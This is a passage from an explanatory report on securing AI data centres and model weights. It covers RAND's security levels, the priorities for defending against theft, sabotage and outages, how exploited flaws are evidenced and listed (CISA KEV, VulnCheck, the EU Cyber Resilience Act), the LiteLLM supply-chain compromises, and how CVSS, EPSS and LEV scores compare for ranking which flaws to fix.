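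The report, which RAND published in July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors and defines five *insight security levels* against the same five classes of attacker. The threats rank very differently for insights than for weights. RAND had scored every human-intelligence vector for stealing weights at 1 for OC1 and OC2, but the experts considered human routes to insights highly feasible for all five classes, because an employee can accidentally give away an idea in a conversation or a conference talk.

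The best defence also depends on the asset. If an operator limits outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, a two-terabyte set of weights would take more than 18 days to leave the building, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. A 50-kilobyte document explaining a training method would take 0.04 seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing up information so that few people or machines hold a complete insight.

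This makes research harder, because researchers work better when they can talk to one another. At the two highest levels, a company may also have to restrict travel and remote work. Under the framework, each company decides which insights justify these measures, and it can choose different levels for different assets. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

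### Theft, sabotage and loss of service

An operator that fears theft should begin with where someone could copy the model's weights and how they could get a copy out. That means finding every copy, moving the copies to a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. These steps don't matter for a model whose weights are already public, and RAND excludes such models.

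Defending against sabotage means prioritising different weaknesses than defending against theft. A limit on outgoing data does little to stop a saboteur, who doesn't need to move terabytes out of the building. It matters more who can change the training data, checkpoints and firmware, and how soon somebody would notice. Operators may struggle to recognise sabotage because faulty chips can also corrupt results. Guo and Tomlinson call this silent data corruption and report that many defective chips get through factory tests. Comparing results across machines can help with both sabotage and faulty chips. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that stopping a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time, so operators should decide in advance when a suspicion is serious enough to halt a run.

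If an operator's main fear is loss of service, power, cooling and the customer gateway become the first assets to protect. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats continuous computing as a national security priority, because US government agencies increasingly depend on AI systems and an interruption could spread to other critical services. For an operator that serves government agencies, a second cooling system may be more valuable than additional security for the model weights.

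Protecting one asset can expose another. Spare copies of a model help an operator recover from sabotage or a failed disk, but each copy gives a thief another target. SL5 also puts secrecy far ahead of keeping the service running. RAND gives the example of a rule against connecting outside equipment to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in production. That rule is reasonable for a secret frontier model but could be dangerous for a system that dispatches ambulances. An operator that aims for the highest level it can afford may therefore make its most important problem worse.

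### Whether to plan for states from the start

Security experts disagree about whether AI companies should plan for the most capable states from the start or first close the gaps that ordinary criminals use.

The best argument for starting with state attackers is that some defences can't wait. IAPS points out that security is simpler and cheaper to build into a new data centre than to add later, and that some features can't be added afterwards. Companies are now building sites they will use for years, perhaps for models much more valuable than today's. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, facilities and staff vetting, so that the United States has the option of SL5 protection if it turns out to need it.

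Waiting for proof of state attacks is also risky. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such attacks are not necessarily rare, since RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Because there are only a few frontier developers, it would be unwise for any of them to assume it is not a target.

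Current defences seem too weak for this. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government should take responsibility for the security of frontier developers and stop treating it as a private business decision.

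One reason to start with ordinary gaps is that states use them too. In RAND's table, exploiting flaws that already have a patch and tricking employees both score 5 for OC4 and OC5. A state has no reason to spend millions on an exotic attack if a stolen password will work. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that too much attention to frontier AI could leave basic measures undone, such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing. Electromagnetic shielding would not have prevented the reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, described in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, in which an unauthorised group reached the Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor.

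Some of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought SL3 was enough against everyone. If either group is right, much of the money spent on going from SL3 to SL5 would be wasted. The higher levels are also far more expensive and reduce productivity far more.

Suppose a state has a 90% chance of reaching the weights by an ordinary route and a 60% chance by an exotic one, and that the two chances are independent. If it tries both, its chance of success is 96%. Closing only the exotic route reduces this to 90%, and closing only the ordinary route reduces it to 60%. The operator should close the ordinary route first, but if it stops there, it will probably still lose its weights.

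Much of the dispute goes away once an operator separates quick fixes from long-term construction. Its security team can work on passwords and patches this month while its architects plan for attacks by states. RAND similarly advises companies to finish one security level before investing in the next, but to start early on slow measures if they need several levels within a few years. A later SL5 standard puts those slow measures first. IAPS, despite its worries about states, would also begin its proposed standard with current best practice.

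This combination is the best choice for a company with secret frontier weights, because the company can correct a bad patching schedule next month but may be stuck with a badly designed building for a decade. An operator that only runs public models has much less reason to pay for secrecy against states, although it may still need to protect its service from a state that wants to cause an outage.

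### Two operators with the same equipment

Two hypothetical companies buy identical servers, cooling, backup power and gateway software, and have the same eight weaknesses. Operator A trains a secret frontier model and serves it only to its own staff. Operator B runs a public model that hospitals and ambulance services depend on all day. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) can help identify a system's most relevant risks, but a simple table is enough here.

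In this invented example, each weakness is as likely to be exploited within a year at one company as at the other. Damage and expected losses are in millions of dollars.

| Weakness | Yearly chance | Damage to A | Expected loss for A | Damage to B | Expected loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copies of the weights in poorly protected storage | 6% | 500 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff logins open to phishing | 10% | 250 | 25 | 40 | 4 |
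| Management controllers reachable from the office network | 5% | 400 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| No limit on outgoing data | 3% | 500 | 15 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Model files that too many staff can change | 4% | 200 | 8 | 50 | 2 |
| Cooling controls reachable from the office network | 4% | 30 | 1.2 | 200 | 8 |
| Backup power that fails if someone cuts the mains supply | 5% | 20 | 1 | 200 | 10 |
| No limit on costly requests at the gateway | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |

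Operator A's top five are the spare copies, the logins, the management controllers, the outgoing data and the model files. Operator B's are the backup power, the cooling controls, the gateway, the management controllers and the logins. Only the controllers and the logins are on both lists, because an attacker can use either to steal a model or to shut down a service.

Small changes in the estimates could change the order within each list. If the chance of an attack through the management controllers were 7% instead of 5%, the controllers would rank above the gateway on B's list. The difference between the two companies depends much less on the estimates. Even if thieves were certain to find the spare copies, B would lose nothing, since anyone can already download its model.

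In practice the chances would also differ, because A's secret weights attract thieves who have no interest in B. A thief might need a stolen login to reach the spare copies, so the expected losses from these weaknesses overlap and A shouldn't add them together. Once A has deleted the copies it doesn't need, a stolen login will be less dangerous, so A should recalculate the losses before choosing its next repair.

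## What counts as proof that a flaw has been exploited

The yearly chances in the two-operator example were invented. A real security team needs evidence for its estimates, and the best place to start is whether attackers have already used a flaw. Evidence of this ranges from an engineer's worry to thousands of victims, and the organisations that list exploited flaws disagree about how much is enough.

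### Six grades of evidence

The weakest grade is a *reasoned possibility*, where somebody who understands a system explains how an attack could work, but nobody has shown that it does. An example is IAPS's concern that someone could tamper with cooling or power equipment before delivery.

A *laboratory demonstration* proves that an attack works under the researchers' conditions. For example, one team recovered a whole model from a GPU's unencrypted traffic, but they had physical access to the machine, which few attackers have.

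*Public exploit code* lets people without the researchers' skill repeat the attack. When Wiz disclosed the Nvidia Container Toolkit flaw in July 2025, it published a three-line exploit. Published code doesn't show that any attacker has used it. In *KEVology*, Beardsley found that ready-made exploit tools often appear days, weeks or years before CISA lists a flaw as exploited. The dates alone don't show whether attackers were slow to use those tools or defenders were slow to notice the attacks.

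*Attempts against decoys* show that somebody is looking for victims, but they don't prove that a real company was hit. Security companies run *honeypots*, fake servers that have no legitimate users, so almost anyone who tries to break in is an attacker or a researcher. LiteLLM, a popular target, is an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to AI model providers and often stores the access keys for all of them. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the company's AI decoys, including attacks on a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers using two other LiteLLM flaws against Wiz's decoys.

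A *confirmed compromise* can prove that a flaw has been exploited, but it doesn't always identify the flaw. Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at three kinds of AI system: a LiteLLM gateway, a document-search service called RAGFlow and a workflow scheduler called Kestra. The LiteLLM intruder collected keys and passwords, copied records from the gateway's database and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. In the RAGFlow case, Microsoft had high confidence that the intruder came in through the service's exposed interface, but low confidence about which vulnerability, if any, let them run their code. That evidence isn't enough to call any of the candidate flaws exploited.

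The strongest grade of proof is a *repeated campaign*, in which attackers use the same method on many victims. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP compromised three software projects, including LiteLLM, in nine days.

### What CISA requires before it lists a flaw

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw to the KEV catalog: a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy such as a supplier's update. CISA replaced its rules on repair deadlines in June 2026, but a bulletin from CISA (2026) eight days later repeats the three conditions.

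CISA counts a flaw as actively exploited if someone has used it to run malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count too, even if the target wasn't vulnerable or was a decoy. Scanning, security research and published exploit code don't count. Attackers may therefore have used a listed flaw against hundreds of companies or only against a decoy, and the public entry rarely makes clear which. The entry gives the product, the dates, a short description, the required action and whether ransomware groups are known to use the flaw, but it doesn't describe the evidence of exploitation.

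CISA's staff are cautious about that evidence. According to *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalog, they meet whoever reports an attack and go through the details. They accept a supplier's own advisory as accurate, but they trace news stories and other companies' press releases back to the original source. If they still have doubts, they make an internal note and wait. Beardsley, who used to run the catalog, says a listing forces more than 100 agencies to act, so a mistaken one would waste a lot of work.

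He also gives a fourth condition, that the flaw must matter to the federal civilian government, which he interprets broadly to include critical infrastructure and technology that agencies commonly use. CISA's public criteria don't list this condition separately, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a flaw is missing because nobody has attacked it or because CISA doesn't consider it relevant.

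The catalog requires each flaw to have a remedy, which can keep dangerous flaws out. Attackers have used CVE-2022-21894, a Windows flaw associated with malware called BlackLotus, and the US National Security Agency has published a guide to reducing the risk. The steps take effort and expertise, however, and CISA can't tell agencies to stop using Windows. When Beardsley wrote, the flaw was still not in the catalog. Requiring a remedy makes sense for a list of jobs that agencies must complete, but operators shouldn't treat the catalog as a full list of what attackers can do.

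### VulnCheck's list and the EU definition

VulnCheck keeps a broader list than CISA, with 4,599 entries to CISA's 1,513 in February 2026, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026). A flaw doesn't need a remedy or any relevance to the US government to be on VulnCheck's list. In *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, Garrity writes that VulnCheck often has evidence of exploitation days, months or even years before CISA lists a flaw. Garrity works for VulnCheck, but Beardsley agrees that its list is larger and sometimes adds flaws sooner.

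On 26 November, for example, VulnCheck listed a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway that lets attackers run commands through it. Neither CISA nor ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has the flaw on its own list (Torres, 2026, *LiteLLM LiteLLM*). A company that runs LiteLLM should install the fix without waiting for either agency. But VulnCheck's list is three times as long as CISA's, so it is less useful to a team that can barely keep up with CISA's unless the team first removes everything it doesn't run.

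The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of hardware and software products, defines a vulnerability as *actively exploited* if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. Manufacturers have had to report such flaws since 11 September 2026, fifteen months before most of the Act's other requirements take effect. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

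The Act's wording is close to CISA's, but it doesn't mention failed attempts, and its preamble describes a security breach that has affected users or other people, so an attack on a decoy probably wouldn't count. The EU duty is wider in that it applies before a flaw has a CVE number or a fix, so it may reveal exploitation that manufacturers used to keep quiet about. Operators won't see most of the reports, but manufacturers also have to inform affected users.

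A flaw can meet one of these definitions but not another. Suppose researchers find a flaw in a programming language used by millions of websites, and the language's developers release a fix. Attackers then break into decoy servers that a researcher has left vulnerable, but nobody reports a break-in at a real site.

CISA would accept that evidence, because it counts attacks on decoys. Under the EU Act, a manufacturer in the same position would probably have nothing to report, because no user is known to have suffered a breach. The difference shouldn't matter to an operator that uses the language on a public server. Attackers have a working method and millions of possible targets, so an operator that waits for reports of mass exploitation is waiting for others to be breached, and may be breached itself.

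### AI software and firmware in the catalog

CISA has listed several flaws in AI software since the spring of 2026. In May it added a LiteLLM flaw that attackers had started using within days of its disclosure (Paganini, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, 2026), and another LiteLLM flaw followed in June (The Hacker News, 2026). Flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, followed in July and August (ThaiCERT, *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow*, 2026; ThaiCERT, *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities*, 2026). On 2 September CISA added seven flaws at once, three of them in software that AI systems use (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026; Security Arsenal, *CISA KEV Alert*, 2026).

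| Product | Role | CVE number | Added to the KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI MegaRAC | Server management firmware | CVE-2024-54085 | June 2025 |
| LiteLLM | Gateway to AI models | CVE-2026-42208 | May 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Gateway to AI models | CVE-2026-42271 | June 2026 |
| Langflow | Tool for building AI applications | CVE-2026-55255 | July 2026 |
| Langflow | Tool for building AI applications | CVE-2026-9198 | August 2026 |
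| LiteLLM | Gateway to AI models | CVE-2026-59822 | September 2026 |
| Starlette | Web framework that LiteLLM uses | CVE-2026-48710 | September 2026 |
| Kestra | Workflow scheduler | CVE-2026-49869 | September 2026 |

The Kestra flaw was the most urgent of the September additions for anyone who ran the product. It lets an outsider get past the login and run commands. FireCompass (2026) reports that exploit code was already public and that attackers were using the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners. Microsoft had published an account of a Kestra break-in on 26 August, attributing it to this flaw with high confidence, so its readers could learn of the exploitation a week before the flaw appeared in the catalog.

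The Starlette entry shows why ranking flaws one at a time can go wrong. The LiteLLM flaw from June lets a logged-in user run commands on the server, so an operator that trusts its users might reasonably put off the repair. But the Starlette flaw can let an outsider bypass the login in some configurations, and someone who combines the two needs no password. Microsoft considers this combination the likely way into the gateway it investigated, and Wiz notes that outside researchers have linked a ransomware group, Qilin, to it. From June until September, the catalog contained only the LiteLLM flaw, so a team that followed it closely could have left Starlette unpatched during that time.

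All but one of these entries concern software that companies commonly connect to the internet. The exception, AMI's flaw, is in a management controller. There may be only one such entry because attackers rarely target these controllers, or because defenders rarely check them, since most detection software runs inside the operating system and has little view of the controller beneath it. One entry is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right, but the second is a good reason not to treat the controllers as safe.

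### The LiteLLM compromise and Mercor

The most serious LiteLLM incident of the spring began with a compromised security scanner and didn't need a flaw in LiteLLM's code. TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua Security that many projects run automatically on their own code. LiteLLM's automated build system installed the tampered scanner, which led to malicious code in two LiteLLM releases on the main public index of Python software. TechInformed gives the dates as 19 March for Trivy, 24 March for LiteLLM and 27 March for another project, Telnyx.

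The releases were available for only about 40 minutes, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), but many companies' systems download new versions automatically. The code exposed cloud keys, login tokens and keys for AI services. The security company CloudSEK arrived at the figure of 2,500 organisations by reconstructing who was probably exposed, so the figure may include organisations that had nothing stolen. CloudSEK cautions that its numbers still need to be verified.

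One victim of the LiteLLM attack was Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Another hacking group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, The Record reported. Mercor wouldn't say whether that claim was connected to the attack or whether anyone had taken customer data.

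The evidence is weaker for the claims that involve AI developers more directly. The malicious releases are beyond dispute, and Mercor confirmed that they affected it. Lapsus$ posted samples to support its claim of theft, but a criminal group has reasons to exaggerate. Reports that the data included AI companies' secret projects were unconfirmed in early April. Meta still paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), while The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI was investigating but had not paused its projects. Meta's caution is easy to defend because a pause can be reversed, unlike the leak of a training method. A customer can therefore sensibly act on evidence that would be too weak to prove a theft.

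LiteLLM was compromised again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company had accidentally published in May. Staff noticed and removed the file containing it but didn't cancel the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). An attacker used the key to take over the project's code repositories and publish a malicious version, which people downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud logins gave access to.

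A team that ranked only numbered flaws in LiteLLM's code would have missed what caused either attack. In March the weak point was a trusted tool in the build system, and in October it was an old key that still worked. Supply-chain attacks can get CVE numbers, but sometimes only long afterwards. In December 2025 CISA listed malicious code in ASUS Live Update, a program that updates ASUS computers. Kaspersky, the security company that discovered the attack, had made it public in March 2019.

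### Whether exploited flaws should come first

CISA advises repairing known exploited flaws before anything else, with good reason. Unlike a severity score, past exploitation shows that a working exploit exists, that somebody thought it worth using, and, in most cases, that they found a system to use it on. The next attacker can often copy the method with much less effort than it took to develop. Exploited flaws are also rare enough for a team to treat separately, since even CISA's older and higher estimate put them at less than 4% of all CVEs. No other public signal based on what attackers have done narrows the list as far.

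The main objection is that the evidence arrives late. CISA's figures from the same directive show that attackers were using 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. CISA says it lists a flaw within 24 hours of having evidence of exploitation, but somebody first has to notice an attack, report it and convince CISA's staff. jericho.blog's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts* (2024) argues that this standard of proof makes the catalog lag behind mass exploitation of some flaws. Akhoundali and colleagues add that staff update the catalog by hand, usually on US working days, so a flaw that attackers start using on a weekend can wait another two or three days.

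Open-source AI software makes the delay worse. When developers publish a fix, attackers can read the changed code and work out what was wrong, often before the flaw has a CVE number. Wiz therefore advises operators to assume that an exploit already exists. This is good advice for anything exposed to the internet but would be unworkable for every component in a data centre.

A catalog entry is also weak evidence of how urgent a flaw is for a particular operator. Beardsley found that only 483 of the 1,488 flaws in the catalog in January 2026, or 32%, would let an attacker take over a system remotely without a login or any action by the victim. Most of the others require a user's mistake or access that the attacker already has. They can still be dangerous in combination, as the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws were, but they don't all deserve the same emergency response.

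Priority also depends on how much damage an attack would do. Suppose a company has a listed flaw on an isolated test server, with a 40% chance of an attack that would cost $500,000. It also has an unlisted flaw in the system that stores its secret model weights, with a 1% chance of an attack that would cost $500 million. The expected loss is $200,000 from the listed flaw and $5 million from the unlisted one, so the company should repair the unlisted flaw first, even though an attack on it is 40 times less likely.

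Fixing exploited flaws first is still the right default for ordinary, internet-facing systems, where most attackers reuse methods that already work. It is a poor rule for the few systems whose loss would be irreversible, which need repairs before anyone has been caught attacking them.

### Why a missing entry means little to a target of states

All lists of exploited flaws depend on somebody noticing an attack, and some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Cryptocurrency miners slow machines down and contact known mining services. Microsoft found mining activity in two of its three cases. The RAGFlow intruder was harder to notice, intercepting AI providers' keys as customers entered them and suppressing errors so that the service kept working normally. If the intruder had also avoided generating the suspicious network traffic that Microsoft detected, the break-in might never have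 become public.

Known attacks are a skewed sample of all attacks, a problem called *detection bias*. Akhoundali and colleagues raise it for EPSS, a daily estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Its data probably favour attacks over networks, which are easier to detect than attacks that need physical access. Lists of exploited flaws have the same weakness. Honeypots, or decoy systems, add to the bias because they catch attackers who search the whole internet for victims, while a spy who wants one company's model has no reason to attack a decoy elsewhere.

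Espionage can stay hidden for years. In October 2023 VMware fixed a critical flaw in vCenter, which many data centres use to manage their virtual machines. Three months later Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that a Chinese espionage group had been exploiting the flaw since late 2021. For almost two years no list of exploited flaws could have included it, because the public didn't know about it. If RAND's experts are right that most well-resourced state attacks stay secret, this one may be unusual mainly because it was discovered.

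A short calculation shows how much a missing entry should reassure an operator. Suppose there is a 5% chance that attackers are using a certain flaw. If they are criminals who attack thousands of companies, someone will probably notice, so say there is a 90% chance that the flaw would be on a list by now. If it isn't on one, the chance that they are using it falls to

(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

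If the attackers are a state's spies who use the flaw against a handful of targets, the chance of a listing might be only 10%. The same calculation then gives

(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 4.5%.

The missing entry cuts the estimated risk from criminals by about nine-tenths but hardly changes the estimated risk from spies. The 5%, 90% and 10% are assumptions, but the conclusion holds whenever spies are much less likely than criminals to be caught.

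An operator of a public chatbot can therefore be somewhat reassured when months pass without reports of attacks on its gateway software. A developer of secret frontier models should be much less reassured by a similar lack of reports about its management controllers or weight storage. The developer should rank an unlisted flaw in those systems by who could reach it and what they could steal.

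## Estimating which unexploited flaws will be attacked

Most of the flaws in an operator's backlog are not on any list of exploited flaws. To choose among them, the security team needs to estimate how much harm each one could do and how likely an attack is. The public CVSS score rates a flaw's severity, while the public EPSS score estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it soon. Many teams also treat a high CVSS score as a forecast of attack, and so spend time on a lot of flaws that nobody attacks.

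### How CVSS builds a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System turns eight multiple-choice answers about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes version 3.1 as the most widely accepted. Four answers cover the difficulty of an attack: how close the attacker has to get (AV), whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control (AC), what access the attacker already needs (PR), and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file (UI). Three more cover the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The last, called scope, covers whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component.

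Each answer has a fixed weight. When the damage stays within the component, the formulas are

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

and the score is their sum, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

Suppose a flaw lets an outsider easily take full control of a program over the internet, without a login or any help from a victim. The first four weights are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which give an exploitability of 3.89. Each of the three kinds of damage has the highest weight, 0.56, which gives an impact of 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds to a score of 9.8. Every flaw with the same eight answers gets this score, regardless of how many servers run the program.

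"Exploitability" here means how easy an attack would be, not how likely anyone is to attempt one. The formula leaves out how many people use the product, whether a working exploit is circulating and what an attacker could gain. CVSS has optional metrics for exploit code and for the importance of the affected system, but public databases mostly show only the basic score. Hellsten and colleagues cite a comparison of about 132,000 CVSS scores with 270,000 EPSS records that found no clear correlation between severity and the likelihood of exploitation.

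High scores are also too common to help much in deciding what to fix first. A team that repairs everything scored 7.0 or above may have to act on more than half of all published flaws, according to Empirical Security, the company that builds the EPSS model. In a survey of 196 professional users that Hellsten and colleagues summarise, people also rated the same flaw differently from one another, and sometimes differently from their own earlier rating.

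### What EPSS predicts

Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that "exploitation activity" will be observed for each published CVE over the next 30 days (Empirical Security, *EPSS Model*). FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the scores for free. A machine-learning model produces them from the flaw's description and references, signs that exploit code exists, and attacks recorded by network sensors, intrusion detection systems and honeypots. The model learns which features attacked flaws had in common, then looks for those features in other flaws.

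EPSS learns from a much broader range of activity than the lists of exploited flaws cover. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions evidence of around 12,000 flaws exploited every month, more than twice as many as VulnCheck's whole list contained in February 2026. Much of what the sensors record is probably automated probing that never leads to an entry on any list.

A 5% EPSS score means a 5% chance that somebody, somewhere, will be seen exploiting the flaw within a month. But the chance that this will happen to a particular operator could be almost zero if the flawed program sits on an isolated network, or much higher if the operator is an attractive target. EPSS also doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do.

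CVSS and EPSS scores can change quickly. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) followed CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in the workflow tool n8n. A week after publication, the flaw had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside scorer and an EPSS score of 3.5%. By day 30, the National Vulnerability Database had published its own, lower CVSS score of 8.8, while EPSS had risen to 63.8%. CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in March 2026. A team that followed CVSS would have moved the flaw down its queue just as an attack was becoming more likely. The CVSS formula can produce the same drop when two scorers disagree only about scope.

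The model also changes. Version 1 was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Version 2, which replaced it in 2022, was a machine-learning model that used more than 1,000 variables, and version 3 used about 1,500, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Version 3 became slightly less accurate over its two years in service, and version 4 replaced it in March 2025.

Version 5 followed on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security trained it partly with the surge in AI-discovered flaws in mind. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23% improvement over version 4 and better *calibration*, which means that the predicted probabilities are closer to the actual rates of exploitation. For example, about 5% of the flaws scored at 5% should turn out to be exploited. These are the company's own results, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test.

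A new version of EPSS can change a flaw's score even when nothing has happened to the flaw. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows that one flaw's score rose about 18-fold on the day version 5 began, from 0.04% to a still-low 0.71%. A team that repairs every flaw above a fixed EPSS threshold should therefore check how many flaws cross it whenever the model changes.

### Estimating whether a flaw has already been exploited

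EPSS covers the next 30 days, but a flaw may have been in the backlog for years. In May 2025, Peter Mell of NIST and Jonathan Spring of CISA proposed a measure called LEV, for Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, which uses a flaw's old EPSS scores to estimate the chance that attackers have already exploited it. With one score *p* for each 30-day window since publication, the formula is

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

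Each bracket is the chance that nobody exploited the flaw in that window. Their product is the chance that nobody has ever done so, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that somebody has. For three windows at 5% each,

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.143,

or about 14%. If the last window is incomplete, its score counts in proportion to the days that have passed. Small chances add up in an old backlog: a flaw that has scored only 1% for 24 windows has a LEV of 21%.

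The multiplication assumes that the windows are independent, which is doubtful. If attackers would have used the flaw either in all three windows or in none, the chance of past exploitation would be only 5%. If they could have used it in only one of the windows, the chance would be 15%. The formula's result in this example is therefore near the top of the range. Mell and Spring nevertheless treat LEV as a minimum, because EPSS can score a flaw too low even after attackers have used it. They had not measured LEV's accuracy when they proposed it, and asked companies with suitable data to help them do so.

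They also suggested taking the highest of three numbers for each flaw: its current EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is in the KEV catalog. This sensibly stops a flaw with a long history from looking safe because its current EPSS score is low. A high LEV is a good reason to look for signs of an intrusion before installing the fix, since a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

Hellsten and colleagues convert a 30-day EPSS score into a yearly one by assuming that it stays constant, so 5% a month becomes about 46% a year. They did this because flaws in power substation equipment have very low scores, as criminals struggle to make money from attacking it. Flaws in the industrial computers that run a data centre's power and cooling may have low scores for the same reason, but a state that wants to cause an outage doesn't need to profit from the attack.

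### Coverage and efficiency

Researchers usually compare ranking methods by two measures. *Coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that the method selects, and *efficiency* is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. In the earlier example of 1,000 flaws, the team that ranked well repaired 100 flaws, including 12 of the 14 dangerous ones. Its coverage was 12 ÷ 14, or 86%, and its efficiency was 12 ÷ 100, or 12%. A team that selects all 1,000 flaws has 100% coverage but only 1.4% efficiency.

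Methods that select different numbers of flaws are hard to compare, because one may have better coverage only by selecting more flaws, which creates more work. If every method selects the same number, the one that finds more exploited flaws has better coverage and better efficiency. This is also closer to the choice a security team faces, since it has a fixed number of hours.

### A fixed-budget test of CVSS and EPSS

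Martinuz and Ceravolo ran such a test on two groups of flaws, one published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and the other in the first three months of 2026. They used archived data to reconstruct the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication, so that neither ranking used later information. They removed withdrawn records and flaws already in the KEV catalog, which left 38,368 flaws in the 2025 group and 15,141 in the 2026 group.

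The researchers then took the top 5% of flaws ranked by each method and counted how many of them CISA added to the catalog in the following 180 days. CISA added 40 flaws from the 2025 group. The EPSS list included 16 of them and the CVSS list 5. A random selection of the same size would have included 2 on average. CISA added 11 flaws from the early 2026 group, of which the CVSS list included 4 and the EPSS list 3. The researchers also tested the top 1% and 10%.

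| Group | Budget | Flaws selected | Found by EPSS | Found by CVSS | Possible range for CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (40 later listed) | 1% | 384 | 8 | 5 | 3–9 |
| 2025 | 5% | 1,919 | 16 | 5 | 3–9 |
| 2025 | 10% | 3,837 | 20 | 9 | 3–9 |
| Early 2026 (11 later listed) | 1% | 152 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Early 2026 | 5% | 758 | 3 | 4 | 1–5 |
| Early 2026 | 10% | 1,515 | 3 | 5 | 1–5 |

The range in the last column comes from ties. CVSS has only 101 possible scores, and many flaws share the 9.8 that the formula gives to an easy remote takeover. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored above 9.8, which left 1,678 places on the list of 1,919, but 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8. The researchers filled those 1,678 places, 87% of the list, in order of publication date rather than severity.

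To find out how much the tie-breaking rule mattered, they calculated the worst and best results that any rule could have produced. Let *a* be the number of later-listed flaws above the tie, *r* the number of places left to fill, *T* the number of tied flaws and *q* the number of later-listed flaws among them. Then

*C*min = *a* + max{0, *r* − (*T* − *q*)}

*C*max = *a* + min{*r*, *q*}.

In the worst case, the *T* − *q* tied flaws that CISA never listed fill the places first, and the listed ones get only the places left over. In the best case, the listed flaws get places first. For the 2025 group, *a* = 3, *r* = 1,678, *T* = 3,743 and *q* = 6, so CVSS would have found at least 3 listed flaws and at most 9, compared with the 16 that EPSS found.

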